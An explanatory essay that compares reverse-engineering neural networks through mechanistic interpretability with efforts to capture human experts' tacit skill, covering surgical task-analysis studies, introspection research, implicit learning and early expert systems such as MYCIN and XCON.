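# Can Skilled Competence Be Fully Turned into Explicit, Checkable Rules?

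## What would it mean to turn a skill into explicit, checkable rules?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but do not, or cannot, put into words. Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but hardly any can explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. An explicit rule, by contrast, states what to do under which conditions, in a form that someone without the skill could apply or a computer could run. The instructions on a tax form are explicit rules. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked how much tacit knowledge people can convert into such rules, and the question became an engineering one when programmers tried to build software from what human specialists told them.

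The question now also applies to AI, because the most capable systems have skills that nobody wrote down. Researchers who want to know how these systems work are roughly in the position of someone interviewing an expert who can't explain his skill, except that they can also examine the inside of the system. Some writers think the long experience with human experts already shows how this newer effort will end. To judge that claim, we first need to know what these systems are and what would count as success.

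### Learned models and their weights

A neural network is a program built from many copies of one simple part, the unit. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by its own number, called a weight, adds up the results and outputs a value that depends on the total. Units feed other units, layer after layer, until the last layer produces an answer, such as a label for a picture or the next word of a text.

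The weights start out random. A training procedure then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a learned model, a network whose behaviour depends on those weights rather than on instructions from a programmer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

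Ordinary software has a comparable split between what the machine runs and what people read. A programmer writes source code, with named variables and comments, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that is hard for people to read. Someone who has only the binary can try to reconstruct a readable program, which is called decompilation. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the parts of this process to those of a neural network. The binary corresponds to the network's weights, and the processor to its architecture, which is how its units and layers are connected. The program's memory corresponds to the activations, the values that units pass along during a run. A variable corresponds to a feature, a pattern of activity that represents something, such as the presence of a car in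 a picture.

The analogy between decompiling a program and reverse engineering a neural network fails in one respect, which Olah points out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Training goes straight from a goal to a set of weights, without any source code in between. Someone decompiling a network therefore has no original code to recover and no guarantee that a tidy written version exists.

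Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt this anyway, by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, traces the first explicit definition to Elhage and colleagues in 2021, who compared the work to turning binaries back into source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states the goal in its strongest form, as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode (a program written out for human readers). In practice, researchers usually break the network into parts and try to work out what each part does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the alternative, which is to start from a concept the network might use and look for parts that match. Both approaches typically produce a circuit, a small part of the network said to carry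 out one behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that most current research addresses only parts of the larger goal.

### One unit, written down three ways

A simple example is a single unit with three yes/no inputs, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Each input has a weight of 1, and the unit outputs yes when the total exceeds a threshold of 1.5, like a majority vote among three committee members. The fourth column below shows the unit's output in every possible case, and the fifth shows the outputs of an arbitrary table for comparison.

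| First vote | Second vote | Third vote | Unit with weights 1, 1, 1 | Arbitrary table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The unit can be described by four numbers (three weights and a threshold), by a table of eight rows, or by the rule "at least two of three". These descriptions agree on every input, which anyone can confirm by checking the eight rows. Real training would rarely produce such neat numbers. It might produce weights of 0.93, 1.12 and 0.97 with a threshold of 1.46, which give the same eight answers, but a reader would need a minute to recognize the rule from them.

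The arbitrary table has no comparable rule. "An even number of yes votes" fits seven of the eight rows but fails when the first two members vote yes and the third votes no. Adding "but never the first two together" fixes this but makes the rule about as long as a list of the three rows that get a yes.

This hardly matters with eight rows. With twenty inputs, the table has 1,048,576 rows, but the majority rule still fits on one line ("at least eleven of twenty"). If someone fills in the table by tossing coins, it almost certainly has no description of a million bits or less in any given language, because there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 possible tables and fewer than 2 to the power 1,000,001 texts that short.

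The example also applies to learned models, whose weights are already explicit. A computer runs them, and a clerk could do the same calculations by hand over several thousand years without having the skill. In this minimal sense, every learned model has a full set of rules once its training ends. People still lack the short, readable equivalent they want.

A network's weights are much more compact than the table they stand for. A table of all 28-by-28 black-and-white images would need about 10^236 rows, while a single unit that reads such an image needs only 784 weights, one per pixel, and a threshold. Olah's hope of understanding networks rests on this compactness. A programmer can understand software that accepts a vast range of inputs because the code does not grow with the number of possible inputs, and a network's weights are likewise a finite description, "if we can somehow understand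 them".

That condition is hard to meet. One reason, given in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, is that a single unit often contributes to several features, and in different ways in different contexts, so a weight that connects two units has no fixed meaning. Even small networks are hard to understand. In January 2026 the research organisation ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks that perform small algorithmic tasks, as hard test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks fully. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, few enough to print on a sheet or two of paper, but ARC's researchers do not think the field is close to fully understanding them.

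### Four tests for a set of rules

There is no agreed standard for when a skill has been successfully turned into explicit, checkable rules. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Four tests cover most of what people seem to want.

Faithfulness is how closely the rules match both what the system does and how it does it. One program could run the committee by counting votes, and another by looking up the answer in a stored list of eight. Their outputs would be identical, but a description of one program would be wrong about how the other works. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with the same measured behaviour may also rely on quite different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by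 changing the activity of some part of the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Completeness is how much of the system's behaviour the rules cover, rare cases included. "An even number of yes votes" covers seven eighths of the arbitrary table. For large networks nobody can count rows, so researchers use averages. One measure that Barez and colleagues list starts from the loss $L$, a number that scores how wrong a model's predictions are. Researchers replace part of the network with a reconstruction built from their explanation, and compare the result with the intact network and with a network in which they have knocked that part out:

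$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{knocked out}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{knocked out}}}$$

If the loss is 2.0 for the intact network, 6.0 with the part knocked out and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the explanation recovers 90 per cent of the difference. This score is an average, so the missing 10 per cent could come from slight errors on every input or from total failure on a few unusual ones.

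Rules are readable if a person can take them in and use them. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring readability by how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's behaviour on new inputs. This is a sensible measure for an explanation of one behaviour, but it is less clear what reading an explanation of a whole model would involve. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), defends full understanding as a research goal while granting that it may not be possible. A commenter on the post objected that a person cannot hold all the detail in mind. The commenter added that asking for answers to one question at a time doesn't help, since a perfect answer requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it.

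That objection partly concerns checkability, which is whether someone who did not write the rules can establish that they are faithful and complete. Checking takes eight comparisons for the committee, but some mixture of sampling, intervention and proof for a large model. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures the field can devise, and that researchers therefore use weaker ones. Checkability is a separate requirement because rules could be faithful, complete and readable without anyone being able to know it.

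The tests often conflict. A model's raw weights are perfectly faithful and complete but unreadable, while a one-paragraph summary of a chatbot is readable but not very faithful or complete. A simple rule like "at least two of three" passes every test, which is why toy examples make the task look easy.

### Why a readable set of rules might be missing

Suppose capable people have looked for such rules and come back with nothing. Four quite different situations would produce that outcome.

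There may be no description shorter than the weights, as with the coin-toss table. That would be a principled limit, one that more effort, money or better tools could not remove. One of the speakers in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* argues that successful networks do not face this limit. The speaker reasons that if a network has more weights than it had training examples, and still does well on new ones, the algorithm inside it must have a shorter description than the weights do.

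A description of a model may be shorter than its weights and still be too long for anyone to read. A model that has absorbed the street plan of every city might have no faithful description shorter than an atlas. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, argues that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and that if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. This doesn't rule out a description shorter than the weights, because a terabyte is a billion kilobytes and the shortest adequate description could fall anywhere in that range. If even that description is too long for one person, no tool can shorten it, but length is less of a limit for a team that divides the text or software that searches it. Nobody holds a whole operating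 system in mind, but Olah notes that people often come to understand even very large compiled programs.

In other cases, a short description exists but takes too much computation to find. For example, a cipher can generate a table from a short secret key, and the table looks random to anyone without the key. The limit is one of principle if no computer that anyone could build would finish the search, and practical if the search is only too expensive today.

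The last possibility is that a short description exists, is within reach, and nobody has found it yet. That limit is wholly practical.

These situations look alike from the outside, so people easily confuse them. The AI Frontiers essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image existed, the problem would have been solved ages ago. Decades of failed attempts are decent evidence against a rule that a programmer could think up at a desk, but much weaker evidence against one that runs to a thousand pages.

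### From experts to models

For decades, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei recalls, the conventional wisdom held that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes. One route to that view goes by way of human experts, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take it. They cite Polanyi, and they give the example of a driver who cannot say why he chose one parking spot over the next. People struggle to explain their own thinking, they continue, and frontier models are now similarly complex, so it is probably intractable to spell out a model's reasoning in full. With the steps separated and the hedges taken off, the inference runs like this:

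1. Skilled people often cannot say how they do what they do.
2. What skilled people cannot say about their skill, nobody can write down as a complete and readable set of explicit rules.
3. So some human skill cannot be turned fully into such rules.
4. Learned models get their skill much as people do, from examples and practice and not from written instructions, and the largest models are comparably complex.
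5. So the skill of learned models cannot be turned fully into such rules either.
6. To reverse-engineer a model fully is to turn its skill into rules that are faithful, complete, readable and checkable.
7. Therefore learned models cannot be fully reverse-engineered.

Steps 3, 5 and 7 are meant to follow from the others. Step 1 is a claim about people that psychologists can test. Step 2 is much stronger, since it moves from what experts can report to what anyone could discover. Step 4 compares two kinds of learner, and step 6 is close to a definition. The word "cannot" could mean a limit in principle or only in practice. Hendrycks and Hiscott write "likely intractable", which is much milder than step 7. Their points about the size of models and the rare cases that any short summary leaves out do not depend on human experts, so they would hold even if the inference failed.

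## How much of their own skill can experts put into words?

The first step of that inference is that skilled people often cannot say how they do what they do, and researchers can measure this. Some of the most detailed measurements come from surgery, where much of the training still consists of an expert talking a junior doctor through an operation. Researchers usually film the expert teaching, list the steps and decisions in the procedure, and count how many the expert mentioned.

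### What surgeons leave out

In a cricothyrotomy, a surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway for a patient who cannot breathe. In 2010, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching this operation, then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview and observation methods meant to draw out the steps and decisions that experts leave unsaid. Three more surgeons underwent the same kind of analysis, and the researchers compiled a reference list of 46 steps.

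*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that when teaching, the experts left out on average 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71 per cent), 14 of the 27 actions (51 per cent) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73 per cent). They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only 3.6 of the 27.

The interviews recovered part of what was missing. In each one, the expert first described the operation freely, which produced 44 per cent of the 46 steps. Structured questions then raised the share to 66 per cent, leaving about a third of the steps still missing. Because both figures come from the interviews rather than the teaching session, the increase measures how much more surgeons can say in response to structured questions.

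Three people is a tiny sample, and the reference list itself came from experts. The list leaves out any step that no surgeon mentioned, so surgeons may omit more than it reveals. They may also omit less, because they don't all work the same way, and a step missing from one surgeon's account may be one he doesn't take. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* analysed 64 interviews with anaesthesiologists about simulated emergencies and found that individuals interpreted and managed the same case differently.

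An earlier study of colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, had similar results. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons known in their department as outstanding teachers, and told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained ("how to do it") | Decisions described |
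|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The checklists came from interviews with these same three surgeons, so every missing item was something that at least one of them could put into words later. The percentages are rough because a single analyst did all the coding and the paper gives the number of decisions on the list as 14 in some places and 16 in others.

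The list of decisions also includes entries such as "Determine how much you can push without causing harm". This alerts a trainee to the need for a judgement, and the researchers wrote a longer handout with options for each decision. But the entry alone is not an explicit rule, because someone without the skill could not apply it. A surgeon who mentions it gets credit for describing a decision without explaining the hard part, which is knowing how much is too much. Counts of this kind therefore probably overstate how much of the skill the interviews captured.

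In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids to hand, and one, picked at random, had a structured interview using cognitive task analysis. The unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a description about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others, but because only one surgeon was interviewed, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the method and how much to the surgeon. The three studies are also not fully independent, since Richard Clark and Maura Sullivan worked on both the shunt and colonoscopy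 studies, and the cricothyrotomy experts taught at the same university as the colonoscopists.

Interviews can also turn up knowledge that textbooks lack. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) describes a study in which Crandall and colleagues asked expert nurses how they recognized early sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in newborn babies. The interviewers used the critical decision method, in which the expert recalls one unusual case and answers questions about each judgement in it. Of the cues that had led nurses to a correct diagnosis, 36 per cent appeared in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. These included poor muscle tone and what the nurses called "sick eyes", and teachers later added them to textbooks. Students would presumably still need to see examples of "sick eyes" before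 they could use that cue.

This work is slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure, and they cite an estimate that an experienced analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture each hour of expertise. The resulting lists can also be long. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts video clips of coronary bypass operations and drew out 137 items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. The effort required is a practical limit, and it may be a large part of why so much expertise remains unwritten.

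### Whether the recovered steps help beginners

When questioned, a surgeon might describe steps that sound sensible but play no part in the skill. One way to test the steps is to teach them to other people. In *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021) found 12 studies that had done this, with 327 participants in all, and pooled the randomized trials that measured the same outcomes. They report effects as standardized mean differences, meaning the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. At a difference of 1, the average person in the better group outscores about 84 per cent of the other group.

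Surgical trainees who learned from material based on cognitive task analysis outperformed conventionally trained ones, with effect sizes of 1.36 for knowledge of the procedure and 2.06 for technical performance, which are very large for an educational method. An earlier meta-analysis of such training across many fields, cited by Zehnder and colleagues, found a smaller but still large effect of 0.87. But each surgical average comes from only four trials, and Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias, mainly because few of the trials had plans published in advance. The new courses may also have been better organized than the old ones, which could have improved results regardless of any steps the task analysis recovered.

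The two studies that tested technical performance in only medical students found no benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some surgical experience before they can use what the experts say. If that's right, the written steps supplement a skill the trainee already partly has. They would not be a complete set of explicit rules, because a complete set should also work for someone with no prior skill.

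### Why practice removes steps from report

Psychologists explain most of these omissions by automatisation, the process by which a practised action comes to need no attention. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) models how this affects what people can report. People can describe whatever is currently in their short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in his head has to remember the 7, the carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, and can report each of them. When the same person adds 3 and 4, he retrieves the answer from long-term memory in a single step, so he has no intermediate steps to report.

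Practice turns tasks whose intermediate steps people can report into tasks whose steps they can't. Ericsson and Simon compare this change to running a computer program in compiled instead of interpreted form. An interpreter works through source code piece by piece, so its intermediate results can be inspected. A compiled program typically runs about ten times as fast but doesn't make those results available. In their model, an automatised skill is also faster, but its intermediate results are unavailable to the person using it.

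Sullivan and colleagues go further and write that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps. That seems too strong, since their own interviews recovered many of them. Still, a surgeon who watches himself on video may be inferring what he did, much as a colleague could, rather than remembering it.

Automatisation also accounts only for knowledge that was once explicit. Surgeons learn many steps from books and lectures before the steps become automatic, and the books still exist. But most native speakers learned the grammar of their language without being taught it in words. Such skills have no earlier text to recover, just as the networks Olah describes have no source code behind them.

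### Confident reports that are wrong

An expert who gives a false report does more harm than one who leaves out a step, because whoever writes the report down gets a rule that the expert does not follow. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often make such false reports. In their best-known demonstration, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually all denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

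In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and then named items in various categories, such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the average frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. After Maier casually set one cord swinging, most people soon thought of making a pendulum, but fewer than a third credited the hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them solve the problem, but all of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord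 had not.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked why they did something, they pick a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than looking inward. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. They varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence a person. In the table, 1 means reports and actual effects rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

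| Judgement of the applicant | Match between readers' reports and actual effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were right about intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, but so were outsiders (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. None of the surgical studies applied that test.

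Nisbett and Wilson's closest evidence on experts, rather than shoppers or students, is a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies mostly on clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Researchers had asked them how heavily they weighed each piece of information about a patient or a share, then compared the answers with the weights that best fitted their judgements. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, though nearly all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspect the agreement came from training, because these professionals learn in school which factors ought to matter and can recite them.

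Critics soon disputed the argument. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves conceded that shoppers might deny the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the stocking study asks people about the causes of a decision, when introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants rules, because a rule has to name the conditions that drive the choice, and the shoppers got those conditions wrong.

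Ericsson and Simon reply that the errors come mostly from asking bad questions. A person asked about something he never paid attention to has to make up an answer. People also tend to offer theories when asked general questions after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?" Ericsson and Simon think it is better to have people voice their thoughts during the task without explaining them. They expect this to slow the work slightly but not to change its course. They would also rather hear someone mention a subgoal unprompted than ask whether he used it, since he could say yes without remembering the process. Later evidence supports part of this. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision were fuller than those made afterwards and gave more insight into the intermediate steps.

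Despite the titles of their papers, the two sides agree that people can report what they attended to but have to guess at the rest. Experts do so much automatically that they have to guess at a very large part of their skill. Thinking aloud is most trustworthy when experts report only what they are attending to, but this covers little of a practised skill. Questioning them afterwards covers more but lets in guesses.

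### Learning a rule without being able to state it

Surgeons may have forgotten rules they once knew, whereas psychologists who study implicit learning try to observe people acquiring a skill they could never describe. Arthur Reber started this line of work with *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967). He had people memorize strings of letters that looked arbitrary but came from a small set of rules about which letter could follow which. He told them only afterwards that there were rules, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They did much better than chance, though they could say little about the rules.

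Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn the player chose the number of workers and tried to bring output to a target. The computer used this equation, with output $P$ in thousands of tons, workers $W$ in hundreds, and a random error $e$ of −1, 0 or 1:

$$P_{\text{now}} = 2W - P_{\text{previous}} + e$$

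Suppose that output was 5 last time and the target is 9. Ignoring the error, 700 workers will reach the target, since 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. But if the player then leaves the workforce alone, as seems sensible, output falls back to 2 × 7 − 9 = 5. To stay at 9, he has to raise the workforce to 900. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also had to think aloud as they played.

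David Shanks and Mark St. John objected to the usual reading of such results in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems* (1994). They argued that a test of what people can report must ask about the knowledge people actually used and be sensitive enough to detect all of it. Reber's participants may never have learned his grammar. Someone who has noticed that certain pairs of letters are common can sort many of the new strings correctly, and people do know such pairs when researchers test for them. Asking these people for the grammar's rules would miss what they know. A factory player might similarly remember a few situations and what worked in each, like the committee program that looks up its answer in a stored list.

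Later work added a statistical version of the objection. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (2016), reviewed 73 studies in which people get faster at finding a target in cluttered displays that repeat. Many had reported that people could not recognize the repeated displays. The pooled results showed recognition somewhat above chance, which most of the individual studies had been too small to detect.

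More sensitive questioning may give people the knowledge it is meant to detect. Nisbett and Wilson recount an older dispute over this problem. In the 1950s, experimenters said "uh huh" whenever a student listing words produced, say, a plural noun, and the student began to produce more plurals. Early investigators thought that students were unaware of this. Later ones questioned them harder and found that everyone who had learned was aware of the connection, but other psychologists suggested that the hard questioning had given them the idea. Interviewers of surgeons face the same difficulty when they use pointed questions to draw out knowledge that mild ones miss.

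The evidence for the first step of the inference is therefore good, if "often cannot say" means that experts leave out a great deal and that questioning recovers some of it. The surgical studies do not support the second step, that nobody can write down what the expert cannot say. Somebody had to state every item on their reference lists, so the studies cannot count knowledge that nobody could state. The laboratory tasks are evidence against the second step as a general claim. Reber's grammar and the equation for the sugar factory were written down before anyone started learning, so a complete rule for a task can exist even when people who perform it well cannot state it. However, these tasks are small and artificial, and a surgeon's sense of how hard to push may have no such simple description. Interviews alone will not settle that, which is why researchers interested in chick sexing, ball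 catching and similar skills have also studied what skilled people look at and do.

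## What happened when engineers wrote experts' knowledge down as rules?

An expert system is a program that reaches specialist conclusions by applying many hand-entered rules. Researchers at Stanford University built several of the earliest in the 1960s and 1970s, and by the mid-1980s large companies were building their own. The builders called their work knowledge engineering. They questioned a specialist, wrote rules from the answers, ran the rules on real cases and took the program's mistakes back to the specialist. This process tests the claim that nobody can write down what skilled people cannot say. It is a more severe test than the surgical interviews, because a program relying only on rules will fail wherever they leave out something important.

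Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the Stanford work, agreed that experts cannot say everything they know. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". But he reported that a second person could uncover this knowledge if the work was painstaking and centred on many specific problems.

### How a rule runs

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on which drugs to give for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, the code that chooses which rule to apply next. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules. One of them, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints in both computer code and English, comes to this:

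> If the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Facts about the patient carry certainty factors too. The engine takes the lowest one among the rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own. If the laboratory is sure of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.9) and a little less sure that the organism is anaerobic (0.8), the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Suppose that an unrelated rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.5. The engine combines the two figures so that each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1:

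$$c = c_1 + c_2(1 - c_1) = 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.52 = 0.74$$

MYCIN chains its rules together backwards, from the goal to the facts. In a consultation that van Melle reproduces, the program asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. If the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply, which uses the answer to judge whether the organism is a contaminant. A second WHY displays the rule that uses this judgement: an organism from a normally sterile site that is not a contaminant is probably causing significant disease (0.9). A third displays the rule that an organism causing significant disease requires treatment (1.0). The program had started from the question of treatment and worked back through these rules to a fact that no rule could supply, so it asked the doctor.

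These explanations avoid the problem that Nisbett and Wilson found in people, because the rule on the screen is the one the program runs. But they may not describe the reasoning of the doctors whose knowledge went into the program.

### How well the programs performed

DENDRAL, which the Stanford group began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks up a sample with electrons and sorts the fragments by mass. The program could list every arrangement of the atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow. It then narrowed the list using chemists' knowledge of how molecules break up, for example that single bonds break more readily than double ones. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, recall showing an early version to Carl Djerassi, an authority on mass spectrometry, who saw at once how stupid it was. They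 asked him what he knew that the program lacked, and a chemist from his laboratory then worked with the programmers almost daily. They say the project succeeded because its problem was narrow and well defined, with a clear measure of success.

Sources disagree about how successful DENDRAL was. Early reports compared it favourably with graduate students and postdoctoral chemists. *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, a sceptical history of the project, calls those contests unrealistic because a working chemist usually knows where a sample came from and how it was isolated. Lindsay and colleagues write that outside chemists used the programs in their own research, but the sceptical history traces only about eight published applications of CONGEN, one of the main programs. Its explanation is that chemists seldom need to work out a complete structure from scratch, and that those who do are unlikely to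 hand over what it describes as the only fun part of their work.

Feigenbaum's example of a quick success is PUFF, a program for interpreting breathing tests. Engineers and a lung specialist in San Francisco used 100 cases to draw out 55 rules, which no medical textbook recorded. Running the rules exposed gaps and inconsistencies that sometimes surprised the specialist. On 150 new cases, the program and the specialist agreed roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. For this task, at least, someone else could write down what the expert had never put on paper. But PUFF started from machine measurements, so nobody had to write rules for skills such as listening to a chest.

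MYCIN had the most careful evaluation. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. These came from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who wrote them or that a computer was involved.

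| Prescriber | Share of ratings "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) acceptable to most judges | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patient | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

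The five specialists averaged 55.5 per cent. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the safest conclusion is that it performed about as well as good specialists. Even that is some evidence against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim that programs of this kind would fall short of real expertise. The low scores overall also show how much the judges disagreed. In one case, two of them rejected the tuberculosis drugs that the majority wanted.

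Yu and colleagues attribute MYCIN's performance partly to thoroughness. Its rules about meningitis covered more than most physicians know, and it never failed to consider a rare disease. The test did not assess the skill of examining a patient and deciding which findings are worth recording, because everyone worked from a written summary by someone who had already done both.

Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for daily use. In *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design*, Slatter draws the lesson that expert-level performance does not guarantee that users will accept a system. Yu and colleagues had left open questions of cost, legal liability and whether doctors would want the program. Doctors had to type answers to dozens of questions in each consultation, which made MYCIN a poor fit for a busy ward however good its rules were.

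Expert systems did better in a factory. A customer's order for a minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation listed many separate parts, and somebody had to check that they would work together, add whatever was missing and decide what went in which cabinet. *R1* (1982) describes a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote to do this, which Digital renamed XCON. A typical rule attached a disk drive to a data channel if the drive had no channel yet and the channel had room. XCON worked forwards from the order to the finished layout, and McDermott found that its rules nearly always identified the right next step, so it needed little trial and error.

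Digital began using XCON in 1980. Accounts usually credit it with handling 95 to 98 per cent of orders correctly. In *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*, Barker, O'Connor and colleagues (1989) estimated that XCON and related programs earned the company a net return of over $40 million a year. This is the company's own estimate, but Digital did keep paying for the system for years. The task suited rules unusually well because Digital's engineers had designed the parts and could say how they connected.

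### Why rules were slow to write and hard to maintain

The builders of DENDRAL noticed early that getting knowledge into the program delayed the rest of the work. Feigenbaum popularised the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for this problem. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, describes the process that took up the time. The expert proposed a rule, the engineer entered it and reran old cases, and the two discussed anything that had gone wrong. The expert then tried new cases until the program failed again, and the cycle restarted.

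According to the chapter, the hardest part came earlier, when the expert and the engineer had to agree on the concepts the rules would use. Experts have a vocabulary for talking to beginners, but it probably isn't precise enough for a program that has to perform well. In the early years, much of the time also went into rewriting the program to handle new kinds of knowledge, so the difficulty lay partly in what experts could say and partly in ordinary programming.

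Slatter also writes that much expert knowledge is hard to capture as rules, and reports an argument that engineers were using the wrong techniques to draw it out. Rules that a program derived from examples were better at diagnosing soybean diseases than the experts' own rules. According to van Melle, some of MYCIN's specialists felt that writing rules had made their decisions more consistent. If so, the finished rules describe a more consistent skill than the one the specialists started with.

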